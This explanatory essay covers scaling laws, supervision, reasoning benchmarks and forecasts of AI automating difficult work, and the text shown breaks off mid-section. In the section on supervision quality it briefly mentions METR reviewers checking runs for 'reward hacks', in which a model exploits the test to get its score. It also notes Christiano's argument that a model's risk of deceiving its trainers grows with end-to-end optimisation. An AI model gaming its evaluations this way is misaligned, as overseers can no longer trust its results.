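# Model size, supervision and reasoning ability in language models, and what they imply for automating difficult work

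## What do model size, supervision and reasoning ability mean, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build it by adjusting billions of numbers until its probabilities fit a huge body of text, then train it further to answer questions, write code and work through problems. In a few years these models have gone from finishing sentences to proving theorems, and forecasters use that record to try to predict when models will do the difficult work that skilled people do now.

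One argument in those forecasts is that models reason much worse than people, so automating difficult work will take larger models. The rival view is that models are already large enough, and that better training signals would close the gap more cheaply. The two sides disagree about the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would raise performance most when the others are held fixed. Their disagreement is hard to state properly without distinguishing between terms that people use loosely, especially "scale".

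### Three things called scale

Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A dense model uses all of them to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into blocks ("experts"), and a small routing network selects only a few of these blocks for each token. Describing the size of such a model therefore takes two figures, the total number of parameters and the number active per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, has about 117 billion parameters in total, of which about 5 billion are active for any one token.

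Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A laboratory can therefore use ten times the compute on a model of the same size by training it on ten times as much text.

Pretraining loss is a result, where the other two are inputs. It is the average negative log of the probability a model gives to the correct next token of held-out text, meaning text that developers kept out of its training. Lower is better. It also goes by the names log-perplexity and cross-entropy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate", and made-up probabilities will do for the arithmetic. Treat each word as one token:

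| Correct next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to 10.13. Dividing by four gives the log-perplexity, 2.53. Perplexity is e to that power, about 12.6, which means that on average the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 12 or 13 equally likely words. If a better model assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.08 and the other probabilities stay the same, the log-perplexity drops to 2.19.

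That calculation doesn't include model size. A bigger model usually predicts better, but so does a model of the same size that is trained for longer, on cleaner text, or with a better architecture. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a model's capacity to a telescope's aperture and the length of training to the exposure time. With a long exposure, a telescope with a small aperture can still resolve fine detail.

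In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's own figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) points out that these figures come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that loss covers only the first stage of training and that companies are hard to compare because scores vary with the dataset and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

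The first problem is large. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, correcting for their tokenizers. Among models with the same loss, general benchmark scores rose over time about half as fast as the best open models improved overall (52%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%). So something other than loss accounts for a good part of recent progress, at least in open models.

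### What the scaling laws established

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or performance from model size, data or compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models and found that loss follows a power law in each of the three. The overview *scaling laws* gives the form as L(x) ∼ x^−α, where x is parameters, data or compute, and each has its own exponent α. The power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and it holds over many orders of magnitude as long as neither of the other two inputs is the bottleneck. This mattered in practice because a laboratory could fit the line on cheap small models and extrapolate before paying for an expensive one.

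Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice that turned out to be wrong. They recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice and trained very large models on relatively little text.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that takes in size and data together, usually known as the Chinchilla law:

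L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, since text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, where A sets its size and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the equivalent for finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same compute.

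Later work has corrected some of the details. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed Kaplan's error on the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Their explanation, as the overview *Scaling Laws* recounts, was that every run used a schedule suited to about 130 billion tokens, which made short runs of small models look worse than they were. Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the discrepancy in 2024 and traced it mostly to other causes, such as how Kaplan's team had counted compute in the last layer and tuned the optimizer. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues also corrected the Chinchilla constants in 2024. The original fit had E = 1.69, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28; after re-extracting the data, they got E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The advice to increase model size and training data together still holds after these corrections.

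More training text can lower loss without a larger model. With the repaired constants, a model like Chinchilla has a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.075. Ten times the parameters on the same text would lower the loss by roughly 0.045, and ten times the text with the same parameters would lower it by roughly 0.043. By the 6ND rule, both changes require the same compute, so near the Chinchilla optimum a developer who wants lower loss has little reason to prefer one over the other. Developers often choose more data because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards, so they now deliberately train well past the optimum. A textbook chapter also called *Scaling Laws* gives Meta's Llama 3 as an example. The 8-billion-parameter version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

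All of this concerns loss on text, not whether a model can solve a problem, which depends heavily on what happens after pretraining.

### Training stages and kinds of supervision

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a passage, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This process repeats trillions of times. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

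Post-training uses a wider mix of methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the text is now example answers written by people or other models. This is called distillation when the examples come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the developer samples several of the model's own attempts at each problem, each usually with a chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer). An automatic check accepts or rejects each answer, and the algorithm makes the accepted attempts more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. Many researchers would describe it that way, but not all.

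Supervision is the training signal that marks out a good answer or good reasoning, and some kinds carry much more information than others. Take a small problem: how many divisors does 360 have? (Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the count is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.)

The least informative signal is the answer alone. The developer trains the model to produce "24" without showing it how to get there. An automatic check provides more information because it can score any number of the model's own attempts. Software tests and proof checkers can do this even when nobody knows the answer in advance. Both signals are forms of outcome supervision, which depends only on an attempt's final result, so both reward lucky attempts. For example, a model that adds the exponents to get 6 and then multiplies by 4 for no good reason also gets 24.

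Process supervision, in which a grader marks each step, would catch that because the bad step would get a bad mark. A full worked solution provides the most information, since it gives the model a target at every token, while an outcome check gives one verdict on a whole attempt.

Richer supervision isn't always better, though. A model trained to imitate worked solutions learns the methods of whoever wrote them, while a model trained only on whether its output passes a check can find methods that nobody wrote down. Worked solutions also cost money. We therefore call supervision good when it is accurate, plentiful and covers the task in question, however rich it is.

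Supervision is inaccurate when a check passes bad work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewers check suspicious runs by hand for "reward hacks", in which a model gets its score by exploiting the test. Supervision is plentiful when there are many thousands of varied problems rather than a few dozen. It must also cover the kind of task the model is meant to do, a condition people forget. A million checked contest problems are excellent supervision for contest mathematics but may do little for a task like choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. RL is harder to apply to such tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

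### How researchers measure reasoning

The simplest measure of reasoning ability is the share of problems a model solves. Pass@1 is the share it solves with one attempt at each problem, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. The two can differ widely. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on every independent attempt, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

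Pass@k overstates practical ability when no one can tell the correct attempt from the wrong ones, and guessing inflates it. Random guesses on four-option questions reach a pass@10 of 94%. Pass@1 is an average, so it hides differences between tasks. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, but METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest.

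Any single benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) also stops being informative once models score near 100%. A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combined 41 benchmarks as of mid-2026. Its core is one equation:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

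C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI fits all the C, D and α values together from the available scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks links them. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

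The index has the same faults as the benchmarks it combines. Most importantly here, developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates its score. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic publishes its own version, the AECI, which uses the same method and adds internal benchmarks. AECI and ECI scores are not comparable because the AECI's internal and public data overlap little, according to *Epoch AI*, a third-party profile.

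Time horizons express ability in units that a layperson can picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty, but people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended.

METR starts by timing skilled people. In an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, one of the paper's co-authors gives a sense of the range. Picking out which of several files is likely to hold a password takes seconds, a short script to process a data file takes minutes, and repairing a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled takes about eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful human times, so that one slow person doesn't dominate, and uses an estimate where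 it has no usable time. Each model then attempts each task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve it fits:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

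METR acknowledges that the estimates are rough. Its suite had 228 tasks as of January 2026, only 31 of them eight hours or longer, and METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The estimates are also specific to software and research work. For tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, METR (2026) estimates that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter.

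A subtler weakness is that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for models barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

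Much the same progress can also look different on the two scales. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points of ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in ECI meant exponential growth in the time horizon. A claim that reasoning improves "linearly" or "exponentially" with size is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

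## Why would a wider gap between model and human reasoning call for larger models?

This claim is easier to find as an assumption than as a stated argument, so it helps to start with an argument in the opposite direction. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, argues for publishing more about what language model agents can do. By agents he meant programs that call a language model many times, give it small tasks that a person could understand, and combine the results in ways a person could follow. If such agents work better, he wrote, developers will reach any given level of AI with "weaker individual models". He thought this safer because he thought the risk of a model deceiving its trainers depended on the complexity of what the trainers optimise end to end, meaning as a single piece and on final results alone.

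The converse is that if models reason badly, or agents combine them badly, reaching the same level takes stronger individual models. Add that stronger means larger, and you have the claim at issue. Christiano doesn't make it. The closest he comes is a remark that treats agents and "larger LMs" as alternative routes to the same capability. So what follows is a reconstruction:

1. Difficult work takes long chains of reasoning, and people get through those chains much more reliably than models do.
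2. A model can take over the work only when its error rate is low enough for the length of the chain.
3. Error rates fall as models get larger, at a rate that researchers can measure.
4. Nothing else lowers error rates as cheaply.
5. So the wider the gap, the larger the model has to be.

Two well-known forecasting models put numbers on parts of this. Neither quite supports the conclusion, for different reasons.

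### Cotra's horizon length

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative" model, roughly one that could speed up economic growth tenfold. Her formula for the neural-network version of the estimate is:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", or second of its own experience. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with that many parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the seconds of experience that go into each data point. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition of H as the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. One word may be enough when the task is predicting the next word, but it could take years when the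 task is running a company.

Cotra gives the example of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and about 3 billion parameters. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points, each an hour long. That comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at the prices she assumes.

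The reasoning gap comes in through learning. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equates to about 3,000 years of human reading, and it was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. She expected a transformative model to need something like human efficiency at learning new skills. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so she thought training might need feedback on a similar timescale. She split the possibilities into three bands:

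| Horizon | Range (subjective time) | Median horizon | Median training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 8.8 hours to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

A harder kind of reasoning can multiply training compute by ten million, but this gives the claim little support because H doesn't change the model's size. Cotra sets the size separately, at around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, by analogy with the human brain. A tenfold longer horizon means ten times the compute for a model of the same size. If anything, a longer horizon is a reason to keep the model small, because every extra parameter then takes more compute to train.

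H also depends largely on supervision. It rises when true feedback is rare, when the available substitutes are noisy or biased, and when an action's consequences take a long time to appear. Better supervision therefore shortens the horizon, and Cotra describes several ways to provide it. A human overseer can reward behaviour that will pay off much later, as parents do with tooth-brushing. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps into a long deliberation, and then train the model to reach the conclusion directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in essentially this way. Sometimes the long-range part of a task matters less than it seems to. OpenAI's Dota bot played games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, and won largely through its close-combat skills.

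How much this helps depends on the mix of short and long tasks in training. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks of about 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8, which changes the compute needed by a factor of about 150,000. Nobody knows how to measure q. Cotra initially expected the long tasks to dominate but ended up very uncertain.

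Later work offers more support for the shape of the formula than for its use in forecasting. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes reinforcement-learning experiments in which compute requirements followed a power law in model size, with a multiplier that varied a lot between environments. But *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Horizon length is too hard to measure, and techniques such as curriculum learning (starting on easy tasks and working up) reduce compute in ways the formula leaves out.

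### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) wanted a method that was easier to test. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, they used pretraining loss to estimate how long a text a model could write before an expert judge could tell that no human wrote it. This method became known as the Direct Approach.

Barnett and Besiroglu take E in the Chinchilla law to be the unpredictability of human text itself. The excess loss, L − E, then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

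Now imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text one token at a time. The judge starts at even odds. Each token shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the right answer by an amount that, on average, equals the excess loss. The judge stops at 90% confidence, when the odds reach 9 to 1. Allowing for the one case in ten where the judge stops at the wrong answer, the average length of text is:

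k ≈ 1.76 / (L − E)

Real judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a "slowdown" factor that multiplies k. With the repaired constants, Chinchilla has an excess loss of about 0.155 per token, so an ideal judge would identify its text as machine-written after about 11 tokens. A judge 50 times slower would need about 570 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

How long a text is long enough? Barnett and Besiroglu could only guess, and the middle of their guesses is a slowdown of about 50 and a text of about 20,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper. To get there, the excess loss has to fall to about 0.0044, which is 35 times lower than Chinchilla's. Lowering the size and data penalties equally would take roughly 25,000 times as many parameters and 15,000 times as much text, for a total of around 2 × 10³² FLOP. (Barnett and Besiroglu used the original constants.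 According to the explainer *Now this is forecasting*, correcting them brings the forecast dates forward.)

In the Direct Approach's calculation, a longer task does call for a larger model. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model nobody can tell from a competent human must itself be competent. They don't assume the reverse, and they point out that a program can be very good at Go while playing nothing like a person. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett therefore describes the result as an upper bound on how hard the training is, not a prediction of how developers will do it. An upper bound shows what would be enough, but the claim that difficult work *requires* larger models needs a lower bound, which the Direct Approach doesn't give.

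The calculation has other weak points. The slowdown factor and the required length are both close to guesswork, although Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring the slowdown with an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. The calculation also extends a fitted curve many orders of magnitude beyond the data. And Barnett and Besiroglu's first distribution gave some probability to amounts of compute that laboratories had already spent without producing transformative AI, so they had to adjust it.

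### A simple version with compounding errors

A few lines of algebra capture what the claim needs. Suppose a task has H steps (from here on H counts steps, not seconds), and that one wrong step ruins it. If the chance of an error at each step is e, and errors are independent, the chance of finishing is (1 − e)^H. Setting this to one half gives:

e ≈ 0.69 / H

So a model that succeeds half the time on 100-step tasks gets about 0.7% of its steps wrong. For 1,000-step tasks the figure is 0.07%.

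Now suppose the error rate falls with size as a power law, e = c·N^(−a), where N is the number of parameters, a sets how fast errors fall, and c covers everything else, including the quality of supervision. Putting the two equations together:

N = (c·H / 0.69)^(1/a)

A task k times longer therefore needs a model k^(1/a) times larger. Everything depends on a. The Chinchilla law offers a candidate, 0.34, the exponent with which the size penalty in the loss shrinks. Two larger values show how much the answer moves:

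| Exponent a | Size needed for tasks 2× as long | Size needed for tasks 10× as long | Compute for 10×, if data grows in step with size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.34 | 7.7× | 870× | 760,000× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 100× | 10,000× |
| 1 | 2× | 10× | 100× |

The same equation shows how much better supervision could substitute for a larger model. Since c and H appear only as a product, halving c has the same effect as halving the length of the task. At a = 0.34, supervision that halves the error rate at every size is equivalent to making the model 7.7 times larger, and supervision that cuts it to a tenth is equivalent to making the model 870 times larger.

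A small exponent makes the required models enormous, but it also makes lowering c very valuable, which is a problem for the claim. If it takes a very large increase in size to improve reasoning, developers have a strong reason to look for another method. With a = 1, halving c only saves a doubling in size, and building the larger model might be simpler.

Using 0.34 as the exponent for step errors is a shaky assumption, because that exponent describes average loss over all kinds of text, most of which involves little reasoning. In a proof, a few tokens may determine whether the argument works, while hundreds of others supply grammar and notation. A model could get much better at predicting the hundreds and barely improve on the few, or the other way round. Finding the right exponent requires experiments on reasoning tasks.

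A rough check suggests that 0.34 can't fully explain past progress. METR's long-run trend, as AI Futures Project reports it, had the time horizon on coding tasks doubling every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or about ten times in six years. If steps are proportional to human working time and the gains came only from size, models would have had to grow about a billionfold. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, so its successors would need more than 10¹⁸, several thousand times Cotra's estimate for a brain-scale model. Models have not grown nearly that much. Either step errors fall much faster with size than text loss does, or c has fallen a great deal, or errors don't compound in this simple way.

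### What has to be true for the claim to hold

The derivation depends on four assumptions, all open to doubt: errors fall smoothly as models get larger, supervision is already near its best, errors compound without correction, and nothing else can substitute for size.

The error rate may not keep falling smoothly as models grow, because some errors may not depend on size. The training data might, for example, contain wrong steps labeled as right. The error rate would then be e₀ + c·N^(−a), where N is model size, and it would never drop below e₀. If e₀ were 0.1%, no model of any size would succeed half the time on tasks longer than about 690 steps. Supervision would then be the only way to reach that success rate on longer tasks, whatever the exponent a.

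The assumption about supervision is the one people most often leave unstated. A scaling curve comes from models trained in a particular way, so extending it shows what larger models could do if nobody improved the training. That is a sensible forecast only if the training is hard to improve. Better supervision might also raise the exponent a, which would matter even more on long tasks. Raising a from 0.34 to 0.5 would mean that a tenfold longer task requires a model 100 times larger instead of 870 times larger.

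Compounding assumes that a single mistake ruins the whole task, but skilled people make mistakes constantly, notice many of them and go back to fix them. If a model, or a test suite running alongside it, catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, which at a = 0.34 is again the same improvement as making the model 870 times larger. *Beyond The Last Horizon* goes further, arguing that people handle long projects with a set of general skills (remembering, planning, breaking work into subgoals, learning as they go), and that once a model has those, extra length should add little difficulty. On that view, going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks takes more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years. The table, which assumes the same proportional increase in model size for each tenfold increase in task length, would then overstate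 the size needed. But it could also be too low, because AI Futures Project notes that people given a hard task usually do better with more time, while the models METR tested plateaued, which suggests that those models weren't recovering from their mistakes as people do.

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's forecast was about right on spending and chip prices but much too low on algorithmic progress, which can substitute for size by getting the same performance from less compute. She assumed 30% progress a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Some of that progress may come from making better use of size, so it doesn't show that size was unimportant. But a forecast based on raw scale would have missed most of it.

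Christiano saw investment in agents as a possible substitute for larger models. He believed that increasing scale and more efficient models had driven most recent progress, but he still worried about what he called an overhang. If companies put billions of dollars into larger models and only millions into agents, a small extra investment in agents could raise performance a lot. In the terms of the derivation, developers would be paying for N when they could get the same result more cheaply.

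### The objection under Christiano's post

The commenters disagreed about what that cheaper way would be. Habryka, the main objector, doubted that breaking tasks into human-readable pieces helped much. Habryka wrote that Auto-GPT, a popular agent that worked this way, "does not actually work", and that existing training already pushed models to do more of their planning internally. Habryka guessed that the fastest route to capable agents would be more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments. Such agents would still run on language models, but they wouldn't be the transparent systems built from simple parts that Christiano was counting on for safety.

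Christiano replied that models came closest to useful work when they copied human ways of working, such as thinking in steps, splitting up problems and using tools. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers after a chain of thought and its answers with tools would keep growing. He was less sure about elaborate decomposition, and gave a 50% chance that splitting work among calls that each see only part of the problem would help about as much as chain of thought. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy". He also revised the post to clarify that he was defending a better understanding of agents and the software around them, not of end-to-end training.

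Another commenter brought up Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had removed parts of the surrounding software one at a time and found that those parts mattered. The commenter accepted that end-to-end training could probably produce a better agent, but said that it was expensive and that for many tasks, spending more computation on a weaker model would give passable results sooner. Habryka suspected that outside developers built elaborate software around models partly because they couldn't retrain them, whereas OpenAI would probably just use reinforcement learning.

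The two positions overlap more than they seem to in the exchange. Further down the thread, Christiano describes using chains of thought and decomposition to get better answers, then training the model on the results. This is close to Cotra's recipe of chaining short steps and then imitating the conclusion, a version of which she credits to him. Christiano preferred to do the training with process-based reinforcement learning, in which an overseer scores each action on its merits without waiting to see its consequences. Habryka expected training to reward finished tasks instead. Both approaches rely on a training signal, and if either works, the fourth premise of the claim is doubtful.

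Habryka's guess about reinforcement learning has held up better. In 2025, METR found that time horizons might have been growing faster since 2024, and suggested that outcome-based reinforcement learning could be the reason. If it is, reinforcement learning has made more than a marginal difference. But METR also said the speed-up might be a one-time gain from easy improvements. In that case, c would stop falling once those ran out, and larger models would again be the main way to get longer tasks done.

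## With equally good training, how predictably does reasoning improve with size?

The compounding-error derivation used 0.34 for a, the exponent at which step errors fall with size, but that value came from text loss. Measuring a on reasoning requires models that differ in little besides size. Such models are rare because developers usually change the data, architecture and post-training along with the size, so comparing last year's small model with this year's large one doesn't isolate the effect of size. Some experiments come closer by comparing models that learned from the same teacher, and others by putting models of many sizes through identical reinforcement learning.

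### One teacher, five sizes

DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1, with 671 billion parameters, and then trained several much smaller models on R1's solutions. These DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are useful for studying how size affects reasoning because they all had the same teacher. If the 32-billion-parameter model reasons better than the 7-billion one, the difference is harder to attribute to better supervision.

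Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five of these models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used four tasks whose difficulty depends on a number n that they could set:

- addition: sum n whole numbers between 0 and 100
- brackets: decide whether a string of n brackets of three types nests properly
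- parity: decide whether a string of n zeros and ones has an even number of ones
- index: return the item at a given position in a list of n numbers

A patient schoolchild could do any of these tasks, and a few lines of code can solve them all. When a model fails one, it most likely made a mistake in the procedure rather than lacked the knowledge.

Laber and colleagues drew 100 random problems at each of 12 sizes, from n = 2 to n = 500, and cut off any answer that ran past 75,000 tokens. For each model they then fitted this curve:

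chance of success = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · exp(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate on the smallest problems, p∞ is the floor that success approaches on very large ones, and ν is the decay scale, which sets how quickly success falls from p₀ to p∞. For a model with ν = 100, success has fallen about 63% of the way by n = 100.

Compounding errors would produce just this shape, as *Faith and Fate* (2023) proved for independent errors. The derivation's (1 − e)^n is very nearly exp(−e·n), so ν is simply 1/e, and the exponent that links ν to model size is the derivation's a. (The exponential has rivals. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a formula with two parameters for error rates on similar tasks, such as arithmetic and list reversal.)

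On addition, ν rose from about 26 at 1.5 billion parameters to about 360 at 70 billion. That gives an exponent of 0.69 (95% credible interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling a model's size lets it sum lists about 1.6 times as long. The exponent borrowed from text loss was about half that, at 0.34. To sum lists ten times as long, a model would have to be about 28 times larger if the exponent is 0.69, compared with 870 times if it is 0.34. Even at 0.53, the bottom of the interval, it would have to be less than 80 times larger.

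The other tasks are less kind to size, and the answer depends on a statistical choice. Laber and colleagues fitted one version of the curve in which all five models share a floor and another in which each model has its own. These are their exponents at the sampling setting that DeepSeek recommends, with the size increase that the better-fitting version implies:

| Task | Exponent, shared floor | Exponent, separate floors | Better fit | Size needed for problems 10× as large |
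| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.69 | 0.58 | Shared | 28× |
| Index | 0.52 | 0.42 | Shared | 84× |
| Parity | 0.69 | 0.25 | Separate | 10,000× |
| Brackets | 0.69 | 0.07 | Separate | No realistic size |

Parity and brackets are yes-or-no questions, so a guess is right half the time. On very long strings, the larger models' accuracy settled near 50%, while the smaller models' settled near zero because they often failed to give any answer. If the fit uses the same floor for every model, it attributes that gap to ν. With a separate floor for each model, the decay scale for brackets rises only from 27 for the smallest model to 34 for the largest, which is 47 times the size, and the credible intervals for both tasks include zero. The larger models may therefore do better on brackets mostly because they finish their answers, even when they are guessing.

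Laber and colleagues summarise all this as "sublinear" growth, which is right but covers everything from a useful return on size to almost none.

The models also differ in more than size. DeepSeek built the four smaller ones on Alibaba's Qwen and the 70-billion one on Meta's Llama, which has a different tokenizer and pretraining, so the base model changes at the largest size. This seems not to matter much on addition, since the 1.5-billion and 32-billion models alone give an exponent of about 0.68. The index task is more worrying, because ν was about 615 for the 14-billion model and only 287 for the 32-billion one. Both are built on Qwen, and a pure effect of size would not make ν fall as the model gets larger.

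Size didn't make the models more concise either. Laber and colleagues found that the length of correct answers grew as a power of n but had no steady relation to the number of parameters. On the index task, the exponent linking length to model size was −0.03, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.25. The researchers suggest that a procedure takes a certain number of operations whichever model carries it out, and that post-training rewards correct answers without rewarding short ones. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model that writes as much as a 7-billion-parameter one uses about ten times the computation per answer.

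### Errors that feed on errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the error rate per step isn't constant, though assuming it is simplifies the algebra. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of several five-letter words. At every turn, they named one word and asked for the running total. The prompt supplied the facts and the plan, so the models only had to carry out the plan.

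Apart from the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters each, all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains did not appear to shrink with size. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law to this, because they had at most four sizes from any one family. (More researchers should be that careful.)

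The error rate also climbed as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier turns. With a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level, and it fell further as they added more wrong answers. Having their own mistakes in the history leads models to make more. Larger models were just as prone to this, while models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. So part of the error on long tasks doesn't shrink with size, at least in models that answer straight away.

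The closest thing to a direct measurement of step error comes from much smaller models. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) describes models that reason by generating a sequence of images, where each new frame is a step. Between 7.6 million and 130 million parameters, the error per step fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.36 on a mixture of arithmetic and factual questions and 0.34 on a curve-tracing task. Those fits predicted the error of a held-out model with 458 million parameters to within 2% and 8%, respectively. The forecast is good, but it extends only 3.5 times beyond the largest model in the fit, and a model of that size is still too small for difficult work.

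### Identical reinforcement learning from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Distillation shows a model complete solutions. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, asked how size matters when the training signal is only whether the final answer is right. They took seven Qwen2.5 models with the same architecture and gave each the same pool of about 50,000 mathematics problems and the same RL algorithm. They ran every configuration three times. Their error measure, L, is the share of 500 held-out problems that a model gets wrong. (They call it test loss, but it has nothing to do with predicting the next token.)

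For each model, the error fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes:

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

C is the compute spent on RL, E(N) reflects where a model of size N starts, and k(N) is its learning efficiency, the rate at which it turns extra compute into fewer errors. Larger models learn more efficiently, but with a limit:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

For the base models (those without earlier instruction training), the fit to sizes up to 32 billion gives K_max = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion. N₀ is the size at which a model learns at half the maximum rate. It's easier to see what this means by asking what ten times the RL compute would buy:

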